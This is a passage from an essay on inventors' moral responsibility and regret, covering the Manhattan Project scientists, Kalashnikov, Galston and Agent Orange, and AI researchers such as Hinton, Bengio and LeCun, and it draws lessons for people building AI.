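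A few weeks later Szilard learned that Otto Hahn in Berlin had split uranium. He saw at once that this might lead to large-scale energy production and, as OSTI's *Leo Szilard* quotes him, "unfortunately also perhaps" to atomic bombs. He reinstated the patent and tried to persuade physicists in America, Britain and France to keep their results from the Germans.

Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia University, responded with "Nuts!" When Szilard and their colleague Isidor Rabi asked him why, Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi answered that 10 per cent wasn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". (Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone also starts at 10 per cent.) Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility, and to Szilard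 it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

In March 1939 Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented a gram of radium and confirmed with Walter Zinn that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi's group found the same. Both groups asked the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers, and Fermi accepted the majority's wish for secrecy. Then Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published. Szilard still wanted to withhold the American results because he thought Joliot would eventually find it a disadvantage that the Americans knew his results and he didn't know theirs. Fermi thought secrecy was now pointless, and the head of the department decided to publish everything. The agreement had failed within weeks, although nearly everyone involved feared the same enemy. By Szilard's account, the decision to publish rested partly on a mistake. Rabi had learned that a physicist in Illinois knew the Columbia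 results and concluded that the secret was out, but Szilard had told that physicist himself and sworn him to secrecy.

Szilard had argued for keeping the physics secret from Germany. When that failed, he set out to make sure that America was ahead. By February 1940 he was so frustrated with the government that he threatened to publish a design for a chain-reacting pile of uranium and graphite unless officials asked him not to and took some action.

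### Einstein's signature

Albert Einstein never worked on the bomb. He first heard of a chain reaction in July 1939, when Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner visited his holiday cabin on Long Island. They wanted him to warn the Belgians not to sell uranium from the Congo to Germany. The plan grew into a letter to President Roosevelt, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed. It warned that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and urged the government to support the research.

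The letter had little immediate effect. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which promised $6,000. An army colonel told the physicists that morale wins wars, not weapons. Union Carbon and Carbide refused to lend Szilard $2,000 worth of graphite. Szilard recalled that nobody in the United States ran an experiment on chain reactions in natural uranium between June 1939 and the spring of 1940. By his account, the work remained a low priority until British scientists showed that a bomb needed only as much uranium-235, the rarer form of the metal, as could practicably be produced. Szilard and Einstein probably brought the bomb forward by some months, but other people would very likely have begun work on it without them.

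In November 1954 Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling that he had made one great mistake in his life, signing the letter to Roosevelt. He added that there had been some justification, because the Germans might have made the bomb, but people often leave that part out when they quote him. They also quote him as wishing he had become a watchmaker, but the evidence for that is poor. In a 1954 letter he did write that if he were young again he would rather be a plumber or a peddler than a scientist, but he was protesting against the treatment of intellectuals in the McCarthy years, and that letter had nothing to do with the bomb.

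### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb. When he realised in 1939 what splitting uranium might lead to, The Independent reports, he tried to put it out of his mind "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease". He joined the project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one.

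In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, came to dinner at the house where Rotblat was living. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", that Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat didn't claim to remember the exact words, but he was sure of the meaning. He had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and he felt he was helping to betray an ally.

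He nevertheless stayed for another nine months. *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical study, quotes his explanation that he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut". Towards the end of 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up, and he asked to leave. Holdren wrote in *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

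Hardly anyone at Los Alamos could have followed Rotblat's example, because they didn't know why he had left. The intelligence chief produced a thick dossier alleging that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the dossier was worthless, but the chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official story, which must have been easy to believe, was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He never saw her again, because she died in the Holocaust.

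Rotblat spent the rest of his academic career on the medical uses of nuclear physics and helped found the Pugwash conferences on disarmament. He didn't think leaving once proved much about his character. Forty years after he left, he wrote of his work on the bomb, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way" if a similar situation arose.

### Why the others stayed

Rotblat asked colleagues why they worked on the bomb before he announced that he was leaving, and he asked many more long afterwards. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the time to argue about the bomb was after the test. Others accepted that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to campaign against any further use after the war. Some agreed that the project should have stopped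 but were afraid of damaging their careers. Rotblat believed that these groups combined were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

He was a dissenter looking back over four decades, so his proportions may be unfair. But his list overlaps with one that J. Robert Oppenheimer gave the Los Alamos scientists on 2 November 1945, shortly after he resigned as the laboratory's director. In the speech, which the laboratory reprinted in 2023 as *Farewell, Los Alamos*, he said the fear of a German bomb had been very strong early on and had worn off a little once victory was certain. He also mentioned curiosity and a sense of adventure, and thought both were right.

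Oppenheimer gave more weight than Rotblat to hopes for peace. Some scientists had felt that if atomic weapons were possible, the world ought to know, and that people would be most ready to deal with the problem just after a terrible war. Some also thought the United States was the country where the weapon was least likely to lead to disaster. This was a serious argument, and it made Germany's defeat a reason to finish quickly. But it supports showing the world a bomb more than dropping one on a city.

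Others did not debate whether to go on. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, said in a 1981 television interview that he had joined because of Germany. When Germany lost, it didn't occur to him to reconsider, and he called this immoral. Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division, testified in 1954 that he and his colleagues did not "start thinking about the moral implications" until after the bomb fell on Japan (Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Bethe had carefully checked whether a test might set fire to the atmosphere, but he gave much less thought to the people the bomb was meant to kill.

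### Chicago protests

Organised dissent came mainly from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had built the first nuclear reactor. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that this was because the Chicago scientists had finished their main task and had time for second thoughts, while Los Alamos was at its busiest.

Szilard was among them. In the spring of 1945 he began to ask what the bomb was for, now that Germany was beaten. Because of secrecy, he could find nobody to ask between the heads of the project and the President. He wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died before Szilard could deliver it. Harry Truman's office sent him to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Byrnes said that the project had cost $2 billion and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. He also thought that a display of American power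 might make the Soviet Union more manageable. Szilard was appalled, and on the way to the station he thought that the world might have been better off if he had been born in America and gone into politics, and Byrnes had been born in Hungary and studied physics.

The Chicago laboratory then set up a committee of seven under James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had left Germany in 1933. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote in *The Franck Report* that scientists had once been able to "disclaim direct responsibility" for how others used their discoveries, but that the danger was now too great. They had built the bomb so quickly because they feared that Germany would build one and use it without scruple, but that reason no longer applied. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. They said the United States might use it on Japan afterwards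 if the United Nations and the American public approved.

The committee had a good answer to Byrnes's point about money. The United States had large stocks of poison gas and didn't use them, and polls showed that the public would disapprove of using gas even if it shortened the war. People could therefore accept that a weapon had been worth making even if it stayed in storage. The committee's forecast was also good. Franck and colleagues thought that other countries might need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. These scientists knew the physics and had spent months thinking about the politics, and they judged this question better than Byrnes, who told Szilard that, according to Groves, Russia had no uranium.

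A military censor blacked out one sentence of the Franck Report so thoroughly that historians couldn't read it for decades. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found the original and made out a warning that sudden use of the atomic bomb might lead other countries to see America as "a nascent Germany", though he isn't certain of the word "nascent".

A committee advising Truman considered the report on 21 June and rejected a demonstration, according to the Nuclear Museum. Scientists helped to make that choice. Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, were among those who advised immediate military use, CERN Courier notes. Their panel said it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They may have been right, and a failed demonstration would have been worse than none.

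Szilard expected to lose but wanted the scientists' opposition on record. In his cover letter of 4 July 1945, sent to colleagues with a draft petition, he noted that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, even though protest would have been dangerous and probably useless. The scientists had less excuse, since they risked only the displeasure of their superiors. In Berlin he had seen people ask what good it would do to oppose Hitler, decide they would only lose their influence, and do nothing. In Chicago he heard something similar from the chemists, few of whom would sign. They told him the only question was whether the bomb would save more lives than it took.

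The first version of Szilard's petition (*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*), which he circulated on 3 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war. It gained 59 signatures, and he softened it to attract more. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), has 70 signatures including his own. It asks that America not use the bomb unless it has published detailed surrender terms and Japan has refused them, and leaves the decision to the President even then. The version Szilard submitted opposed using the bomb without warning, though writers often describe it as a petition against using the bomb at all.

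This caution reflected opinion in the laboratory. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July, only three wanted to keep the weapon secret and not use it in the war. Twenty-three favoured whatever was militarily most effective, and the largest group, 69, wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance for the Japanese to surrender. Neither Truman nor his secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and noted when each had left the project, probably to punish them.

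### What Oppenheimer regretted

Oppenheimer was closer to the bomb than any other scientist, and people have quoted him so often that it is hard to tell what he thought. The most famous line, "Now I am become Death, the destroyer of worlds", comes from Hindu scripture. In a 1965 television documentary, he said he had remembered it when he saw the first test. Nobody reported him saying it aloud at the time. His brother Frank, who was with him, thought they had said only, "It worked."

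In the November 1945 speech he defended what they had done. After listing everyone's motives, he said the real reason was an "organic necessity". He told them that scientists could not hold back from work like this because they believe it is good to find out how the world works and to give humanity as much power over it as possible. He had no patience with people who tried to "wiggle out" by talking about the peaceful benefits of atomic energy, although he thought those benefits were real. He also proposed that countries set up a joint atomic energy commission and that "no bombs be made".

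He pointed out a weakness in this defence himself earlier in the same speech, when he said that atomic weapons involved no revolutionary ideas and that he didn't think any of the scientists had learned very much, in a deep sense, from the work. If so, the value of knowledge can justify the discovery of fission in 1938 but does little to justify Los Alamos, which was there to turn known physics into a working bomb. Many AI researchers also describe themselves as explorers. That is fair for some, but making a known kind of model larger and cheaper to run is closer to what Los Alamos did.

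Oppenheimer sounded different two years later, in a 1947 lecture at MIT published as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948). He said that "in some sort of crude sense" the physicists "have known sin", and that they couldn't lose this knowledge. People usually quote only the words about sin, but just before them he said that physicists felt responsible for suggesting, supporting and largely achieving atomic weapons, and that the weapons "as they were in fact used" had shown how inhuman modern war was.

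This was not a retraction. In the same lecture he said that a scientist's true responsibility is "to the integrity and vigor of his science". He thought that asking scientists to answer for the results of their work amounted to little more than telling them to be "properly uncomfortable". The two speeches are consistent if he believed that physicists had done something terrible that, as scientists, they could not have refused to do. Some of his colleagues found the talk of sin self-important. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the bomb, reportedly said that people sometimes confess to a sin to take credit for it.

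On a visit to Tokyo in 1960, Oppenheimer said that the trip hadn't made him regret his part in the technical success of the bomb. He added that he did feel bad, but no worse than the night before. He seems to have been deeply troubled by the results and by the arms race, but he never said publicly that he should have turned the job down.

### Technical sweetness

In October 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists that advised the government against developing the hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reprints his admission that he had signed a statement saying "a super bomb should never be produced", and that he had therefore opposed the whole programme, not just a rushed one. Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. A year later Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that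 looked as if it would work, and Oppenheimer stopped objecting.

In April 1954, at a hearing to decide whether he could keep his security clearance, Oppenheimer had to explain why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he said, and you argue about what to do with it only afterwards. He said it had been the same with the atomic bomb. Three days later he said that the 1949 design had been so clumsy that people could ask whether they wanted the weapon at all, but that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

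The remark is alarming because the moral objections of 1949 didn't depend on the design being clumsy. The committee's majority had warned that the weapon might become one of genocide, and a better design only made that more likely. But his accusers were suggesting that he had held back the hydrogen bomb out of disloyalty, so he had every reason to present himself as willing to build whatever worked. He also testified that he would have done anything he was asked if he had thought it "technically feasible". The remark is therefore better evidence of how he wanted to appear in 1954 than of what motivated him in 1943.

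Freeman Dyson, the physicist whom Joy quoted on technical arrogance, described the same attraction with less at stake. He was too young for the Manhattan Project but worked in the late 1950s on a spaceship that nuclear explosions would propel. In the documentary *The Day After Trinity*, he said that scientists find the "glitter" of nuclear weapons irresistible because it lets them release the energy that fuels the stars and lift a million tons of rock into the sky. Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* says that Dyson also accused Oppenheimer of a "Faustian bargain". Dyson felt the attraction in peacetime, on a project meant for exploring the planets, which suggests that it doesn't depend on having an enemy.

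### Those who had no regrets

Teller thought the scientists had stopped too soon. He received Szilard's petition at Los Alamos in July 1945 and replied that happening to have worked out this dreadful thing didn't entitle the scientists to a say in its use. According to Time, he testified in 1954 that America could have kept many more people working on the hydrogen bomb after the war if men like Oppenheimer had lent "just moral support". Coming from an opponent, this is some evidence that a famous scientist's reluctance can slow a project.

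Luis Alvarez flew in one of the planes that accompanied the Hiroshima bomber. On the way back, he wrote to his young son that he had some regrets about the thousands of civilian casualties, tempered by the hope that such a terrible weapon would prevent further wars. He had no such doubts about the hydrogen bomb. According to Time, he testified in 1954 that his overpowering reason for wanting it was that Americans might otherwise wake up one day to pictures of a Soviet one. Harold Agnew, who was on the same flight and later directed Los Alamos, met survivors of the bombing on Japanese television in 2005 and refused to apologise.

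The guilt some scientists felt doesn't show that those who felt none were wrong, and the latter's position is not obviously worse reasoned than Szilard's. They may have been right if the bomb ended a war that would have killed far more people, and if fear of nuclear weapons has since kept the great powers from fighting each other. Historians still dispute whether the bomb ended the war, and deterrence could fail at any time.

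### How far the case transfers

The bomb was an easy case under the four tests applied earlier to tools. It had one purpose, the scientists made the product itself, and their only customer was at war. Nobody at Los Alamos could claim not to have known what it was for. By contrast, someone who writes training software or improves a chip has thousands of customers, most of them harmless, and will never meet the dangerous ones.

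Szilard's position in early 1939 is a closer match. His finding could lead to power stations, medical isotopes or bombs, no government wanted it yet, and he could see the danger better than nearly anyone. A pretraining researcher in 2026 is in much the same position, with the large difference that companies are competing to pay for the work. Columbia paid Szilard $4,000 a year from November 1940, a deliberately low salary because he had persuaded the government to fund the work and it might fail. If curiosity and worry about their careers were enough to keep most scientists at Los Alamos, also owning shares in a trillion-dollar company is unlikely to make it easier for AI researchers to leave.

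The risk was also unequal, as in the economist's moral hazard, because the first to suffer would be civilians in Japanese cities, who had no say in the work done in Chicago and New Mexico. But the Franck committee's most vivid fear was for American cities in the next war, which partly explains its caution. AI researchers who expect AI to replace humanity are in the same position as the committee, since their work endangers them and their families too.

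Governments could control the bomb partly because it needed uranium and enormous factories. Training the largest AI models also takes a lot of visible equipment, which makes them more like the bomb than Joy expected in 2000. Published methods and free software are not like the bomb at all, and a toolmaker who has released them can't do what Rotblat did, because leaving wouldn't withdraw them.

### When the original reason ends

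The case is most instructive about conditional reasons. The scientists had said, in effect, that they would build the bomb because Germany might. When that stopped being true, other reasons were already available, including the war with Japan, rivalry with the Soviet Union, the $2 billion cost and the wish to see whether the bomb worked. Any of these might have been good enough, but hardly anyone had to defend them as they would have if someone had proposed starting the Manhattan Project in December 1944.

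Rotblat could stop because his reason for working on the bomb depended on a fact about the world. Once he knew that the Germans had given up, he didn't need to decide whether his work was doing more harm than good, the judgement toolmakers are worst at. This makes his rule better than Joy's, which would take effect only when Joy changed his mind about his own work. Rotblat still took most of a year to stop after the dinner with Groves, and he had to wait for intelligence that other people controlled. Germany had dropped its attempt at a bomb in 1942.

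Commercial tools rarely come with such a clear condition. A company may build a model to help doctors, please investors and stay ahead of a careless rival, and if one of these reasons disappears, the work continues for the others. There is also no event like a surrender to show when a reason no longer applies. Researchers who say they work on AI only because of a rival could still write down which rival they mean, what evidence would show that it had fallen behind, and who will check. Otherwise, it is too easy to replace that rival with another. Groves was already thinking of the Soviet Union in March 1944, and by 1949 Alvarez was citing the Soviet threat to argue for the hydrogen bomb, much as Szilard had cited the German one ten years before.

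## Regret: what it shows when an inventor feels it

When inventors say they regret something they made, listeners tend to take it as an admission of wrongdoing, though often the inventors have said only that things turned out badly. Einstein and Oppenheimer both qualified their remarks about the bomb more than the famous quotations suggest.

### Remorse, agent-regret and ordinary regret

People feel remorse about a wrong they have done, believing they should have acted differently given what they knew at the time. Ordinary regret is the wish that events had gone another way, and people can feel it about events they have no personal connection to, such as a flood on another continent.

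Bernard Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what a lorry driver feels after running over a child through no fault of his own, because he thought neither "regret" nor "remorse" fitted. In Sussman's version of the example (*Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, 2014), the driver is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when the child darts out. He has nothing to feel remorse for, yet most people would expect him to feel something like self-reproach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), the central thought in agent-regret is that it would have been much better to have acted otherwise, and the feeling may include a willingness to compensate the person harmed. A bystander could be just as upset without feeling any need to compensate anyone.

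The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks a driver who reproaches himself for something he knows wasn't his fault is showing a "nameless virtue", even if he looks confused. The virtue is taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions even when one isn't to blame for them. She compares it to generosity, since both go beyond what justice requires. If she is right, people can admire the driver's feeling without treating it as evidence that he did anything wrong.

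Toolmakers are further from the harm than the driver, whose own lorry hit the child. Other people's choices, sometimes dozens of them, come between a tool and its effects. If agent-regret were fitting no matter how many choices came between, Joy would have reason to feel it about every fraud planned in vi. At some point agent-regret must fade into ordinary regret, and the lorry example doesn't help us find that point.

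### Two inventors and one disaster

Suppose two chemists each publish a compound that makes crops flower early. They take the same care and know the same things. An army turns the first chemist's compound into a weapon, but the second's can't be used as one. If the first chemist deserves more blame, it is entirely because of luck.

Philosophers call this moral luck. It conflicts with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the control principle, which is that people can be morally judged for something only to the extent that it depends on things under their control. Most people accept the principle when they read it but then break it. If two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and only one of them hits and kills a child, people usually blame that driver more. Hartman defends this reaction in *Accepting Moral Luck*, arguing that a reckless driver who kills a pedestrian really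 is more blameworthy than one who doesn't. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman separates how much people are responsible for from how blameworthy they are. On his view, only the unlucky driver is responsible for a death, but both drivers are equally to blame.

Zimmerman's view suits toolmakers better, because they need a standard they can apply before they know how things will turn out. Some psychology also supports it. Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found that people who read both stories side by side tended to blame the two characters equally. People who read only one story gave more blame when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they assumed that the character had been more negligent. The public usually hears only one story about inventors. It learns about the one whose invention did harm and seldom about a colleague who did much the same work with no ill effects, so it can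 easily assume that the first was careless. Inventors may make the same mistake when they look back on their own work.

### The rifle designer and the dynamite maker

Mikhail Kalashnikov designed the AK-47 assault rifle in 1947. In January 2014, a few weeks after his death, the newspaper *Izvestia* published a letter he had sent to Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church. "My spiritual pain is unbearable," he wrote, in the translation quoted by WGBH (2014). He asked whether he, a Christian, was to blame for the deaths his rifle had caused.

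The letter appears to be genuine. IBTimes UK's *AK-47 Inventor Mikhail Kalashnikov Haunted by Ghosts of Rifle's Victims* reports that a spokesman for the Patriarch confirmed it. WGBH dates the letter to May 2012 and IBTimes UK dates it to April 2013. The later date fits better, because Kalashnikov gave his age as 93 and he didn't turn 93 until November 2012.

*Kalashnikov Repented Over AK-47 Deaths to Patriarch, Report Says* (Sukhov, 2014) quotes the letter, in which Kalashnikov asked if he was responsible for the dead "even if they are enemies". This is unusual because arms designers who feel uneasy generally worry about criminals and child soldiers, while he was also asking about the use he had intended. "Repented" is too strong, since he asked a question and didn't answer it. He also wondered why God had allowed people to be envious, greedy and aggressive, which shifts much of the blame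 away from him. RNZ, citing the BBC, reports that he had earlier refused to accept responsibility for the deaths.

Kalashnikov had always known what a rifle was for, but he joined the Church at 91 and seems to have changed the standard he judged himself by. His distress therefore shows a good deal about his conscience but nothing about what he could have foreseen. It also does not settle whether he had done wrong. The Patriarch replied that he was an "example of patriotism", and if defending his country justified the work, he had no reason for remorse.

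The evidence is much weaker for Alfred Nobel, the Swedish inventor of dynamite. In the popular story, a French newspaper mistook his brother's death in 1888 for his own and announced that the "merchant of death" was dead, and the shock led him to found a peace prize. At least one French paper did print a hostile notice by mistake, but that headline has proved very hard to find in any newspaper of the time, and no known letter of Nobel's links the incident to his will.

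Nobel may have had private regrets, but his reported words are closer to a theory of deterrence. The peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner recalled him telling her that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses, because armies that could destroy each other in a second would disband. In 1894 he bought the Bofors arms works. In a speech in December 1945, when many physicists had reason to examine their own consciences, Einstein helped to spread the idea that the prize was an act of atonement.

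### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a book explaining his change of mind. In 1966 he had published a description of ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Without understanding what a person typed, it looked for key words and turned the statement back as a question, so someone who mentioned their mother might be asked to say more about their family.

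In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum described how his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients. He was startled by how quickly sensible people became attached to something so simple, and he concluded that computers should not do certain jobs even if they become able to.

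Weizenbaum felt something closer to alarm at what other people wanted to build next. It was not remorse, because writing ELIZA had wronged nobody. But it is better evidence than Kalashnikov's letter. Weizenbaum had learned something about people that he hadn't known when he wrote the program, he could say exactly what it was, and he published his conclusions while he still worked in the field and many of his colleagues disagreed with him.

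### Galston's soybeans

Arthur Galston was a botanist whose early research became part of the history of Agent Orange, the herbicide that American forces sprayed over Vietnam. Of these inventors, he most resembles a toolmaker, because he had no weapon in mind and other people put his work to a use he never intended. Popular accounts make the connection sound direct. Chou, in *Arthur William Galston (1920–2008)*, writes that his dissertation led others to develop Agent Orange, and the University of Illinois's *Arthur W. Galston* (2004) describes the herbicide as modelled in part on a compound he discovered there.

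Galston's own account, in a 1973 essay for The Key Reporter, is more modest. He started graduate work in 1940 hoping to find the hormone that makes plants flower, a discovery that might have greatly increased the food supply. He found that triiodobenzoic acid (TIBA) gave soybean plants more flowers and fruit if they had first had days of the right length, but too much of it made them drop their leaves and buds. He finished his thesis and left for war work, then military service.

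When Galston came back, he learned that two groups had taken up the finding. A chemical company was developing TIBA to improve soybean harvests, and it stayed on sale for more than a decade. The army's chemical laboratories in Maryland had looked into using it to strip the leaves from jungles. The army never used TIBA in war, but Galston believed that studying it had "helped pave the way" for the chemicals it did use.

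Even that may overstate his part. Agent Orange was a mixture of two other compounds, 2,4-D and 2,4,5-T. Zierler (2008), in *Inventing Ecocide*, a history of the herbicide programme, found that scientists in at least five laboratories discovered 2,4-D and its relatives independently, often unaware of each other because of wartime secrecy. (In a footnote Zierler calls Galston's finding instrumental, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of that history.) The military idea also came before Galston's discovery in 1942. Meselson (2017), in *From Charles and Francis Darwin to Richard Nixon*, reports that a few days after America entered the Second World War, Ezra Kraus, head of the botany department at the University of Chicago, wrote a memo proposing to spray plant chemicals to destroy Japanese rice crops and expose military depots hidden in forests.

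A reasonable botanist in Galston's position could not have foreseen this, since the memo went to a wartime advisory committee and the research that followed was secret. He was neither reckless nor negligent, and Agent Orange would almost certainly have existed without him. Compared with the lorry driver, he had little reason to feel even agent-regret. Yet he told Zierler in 2007 that his long preoccupation with the subject probably came from a guilt complex. At 85 he was still telling students about it. "I feel this responsibility," he said at a college lecture reported by Lambeck in the *Connecticut Post*.

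If Galston accepted some responsibility for the defoliation, he also deserved some credit for helping to make soybeans a profitable American crop. People rarely ask inventors about the benefits of their work. Kraus, whose memo was much more directly connected to the spraying, rarely appears in popular stories about scientific guilt. So the strength of a person's regret is a poor guide to how much they contributed.

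Galston's feeling led him to do something useful. In September 1966 he and eleven other plant physiologists wrote to President Johnson. They warned that herbicides meant for trees could also affect food crops, that some might remain in the soil for years, and that nobody could promise they were harmless to people. Two weeks later an assistant secretary of state replied that his concerns were unfounded. Galston's own professional society refused even to put the subject on a meeting agenda. A group of scientists bought a full-page advertisement in the journal *Science* asking for support, but the response didn't cover the cost.

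The protests helped prompt laboratory tests, which found that 2,4,5-T caused birth defects in mice and rats. Chemists soon traced much of the danger to dioxin, a poisonous impurity. In October 1969 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, took an early copy of the results to President Nixon's science adviser, who telephoned the Pentagon during their meeting. The government announced restrictions that day and stopped using Agent Orange in Vietnam the following April. In 1970 Galston proposed making the deliberate destruction of an environment an international crime, which he called "ecocide".

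This came too late to prevent most of the spraying in Vietnam. By Meselson's figures, American forces sprayed about 73 million litres of herbicide over 15 per cent of South Vietnam's land, with nearly four-fifths of the herbicide sprayed between 1966 and 1969, while Galston and his colleagues were protesting. Galston had no reason to withhold his finding before he published it, and afterwards he had only his reputation and his knowledge of plants to use in opposing the spraying.

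He concluded from this that scientists can't stay innocent by avoiding projects with destructive aims, because almost any finding can be turned to bad use. He wrote in 1973 that they should follow a discovery "until the end, wherever that happens to be", since their responsibility doesn't always stop when they publish. He admitted that this took time away from research and could make colleagues respect them less. He also declined to call it a moral obligation, and asked reluctant colleagues at least to alert politicians or social scientists.

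Nobody could follow every finding in this way for a whole career. But it's a workable rule for the few findings that somebody has begun to use dangerously, especially when the inventor understands the danger better than the users do. This is a stricter standard than Joy's, who felt a new responsibility only for his future work. Galston argued that what people learn later can give them new duties towards old work.

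### Hinton's regret, as reported and as stated

Reports of Geoffrey Hinton's regret differ. The *New York Times* wrote in May 2023 that a part of him now regretted his life's work. The headline on Prakash's report for *Fortune* the same day left out the "part of him". Neither article quotes Hinton using the word "regret" about his work. Later that year the journalist Joshua Rothman, who had interviewed him at length for the *New Yorker*, said in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that Hinton "doesn't regret what he did" but was frightened by it.

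In December 2024, when Hinton was in Stockholm to receive the Nobel Prize in physics, he said he had no guilty regret, which he defined as regret for doing something that you knew at the time you shouldn't do (CKPG Today, *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner*, 2024). "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," he said. But he thought it might be unfortunate that superintelligence would arrive sooner than he had expected, and he wished he had thought about safety earlier.

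Under Hinton's definition, only people who knowingly do wrong can feel guilty regret, which leaves out negligence. His wish that he had thought about safety sooner bears on whether he was negligent. When Rothman asked why he hadn't worried in earlier decades, Hinton explained that he had thought machines were perhaps a hundred years from where they had got to by 2023, so there seemed to be plenty of time.

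This is a good defence for the 1980s, but a less complete one for the years after neural networks began to succeed. In 2015 the *New Yorker* reported a conversation between Hinton and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Hinton said he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070 and feared that governments would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

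Hinton had evidently heard the warning by then, even if he thought the danger was remote. Most of his colleagues shared his forecast, so it would be harsh to call him reckless. But believing the danger was fifty years away gave him a reason to start some safety work early rather than leave it all until later, and he now says he wishes he had. His regret falls somewhere between agent-regret and mild remorse.

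### Bengio and LeCun

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. The three have known each other for decades and had access to much the same evidence, but they now feel very differently about that work.

Bengio told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. In an essay published that August, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he described how hard it is for researchers to accept a conclusion that calls into question their role and the value of their work. Like Hinton, he had believed human-level machines were a long way off, and ChatGPT changed his mind.

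Bengio's account is valuable because it gives a reason why he was slow to accept the danger. The earlier worry was that pay and pride would lead toolmakers to doubt the danger. Bengio, a leading toolmaker, describes feeling that sort of pressure himself, even though he had stayed at a university when he could have earned far more elsewhere. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to design AI systems that are safe from the start. Launching it is stronger evidence of what he would do differently than anything he could say in an interview.

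LeCun has no such regret. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI threatening humanity was nonsense. In May of that year he wrote that people needed at least a hint of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before rushing to control machines much smarter than themselves. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that would pursue more capable AI by another route, because he thought language models could not reach human-level intelligence.

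LeCun's comparison with a cat is less convincing now that AI agents do skilled research, and their lack of a cat's physical skills hardly matters here. But he could be wrong about how capable the systems are and still be right that people can control them. He rejects the second premise of the argument drawn from Joy's essay, that work like his makes human replacement more likely, but he doesn't deny that inventors are responsible for what they make. Anyone who sincerely rejects that premise has nothing to regret.

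The three therefore differ mostly because their forecasts differ. Counting how many of them are sorry adds no information about the danger, though their reasons for expecting or dismissing it may.

### What regret is evidence of

Regret is overrepresented in news stories about inventors, because remorseful inventors make good stories. Suppose that a thousand inventors have made something harmful and fifty of them regret it. If reporters write about forty of those fifty and ten of the other 950, readers will find regret in 80 per cent of the stories, although only 5 per cent of the inventors feel it. In practice, journalists have asked Hinton about his regrets for years, whereas few people could name a chemist who developed 2,4,5-T, let alone say how that chemist felt.

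Inventors also tend to express regret when they have little to lose by it. Kalashnikov wrote his letter in his nineties, after a lifetime of honours, and Hinton gave his fullest answer three days before he collected a Nobel Prize. Both may be sincere, but their regret is weak evidence that they would have given up the work when they were young and had much to gain from it, and Hinton says he wouldn't have.

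The most trustworthy part of an inventor's regret is usually the specific mistake they describe, particularly when records from the time confirm it. Hinton and Bengio both say they expected far more time than they got. The 2015 conversation confirms this for Hinton and shows that he had encountered the argument for concern. Two eminent people making the same mistake is a small sample, but it should worry anyone who is now putting off safety work because the danger seems distant.

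These inventors seldom say that they should not have done the original research. Galston wanted scientists to keep track of their discoveries, and Bengio wished he had put safety first. Critics of toolmakers often quote such people as if they opposed the work itself, but most of these inventors have not gone that far. Their testimony supports paying attention earlier, while there is still something to change.

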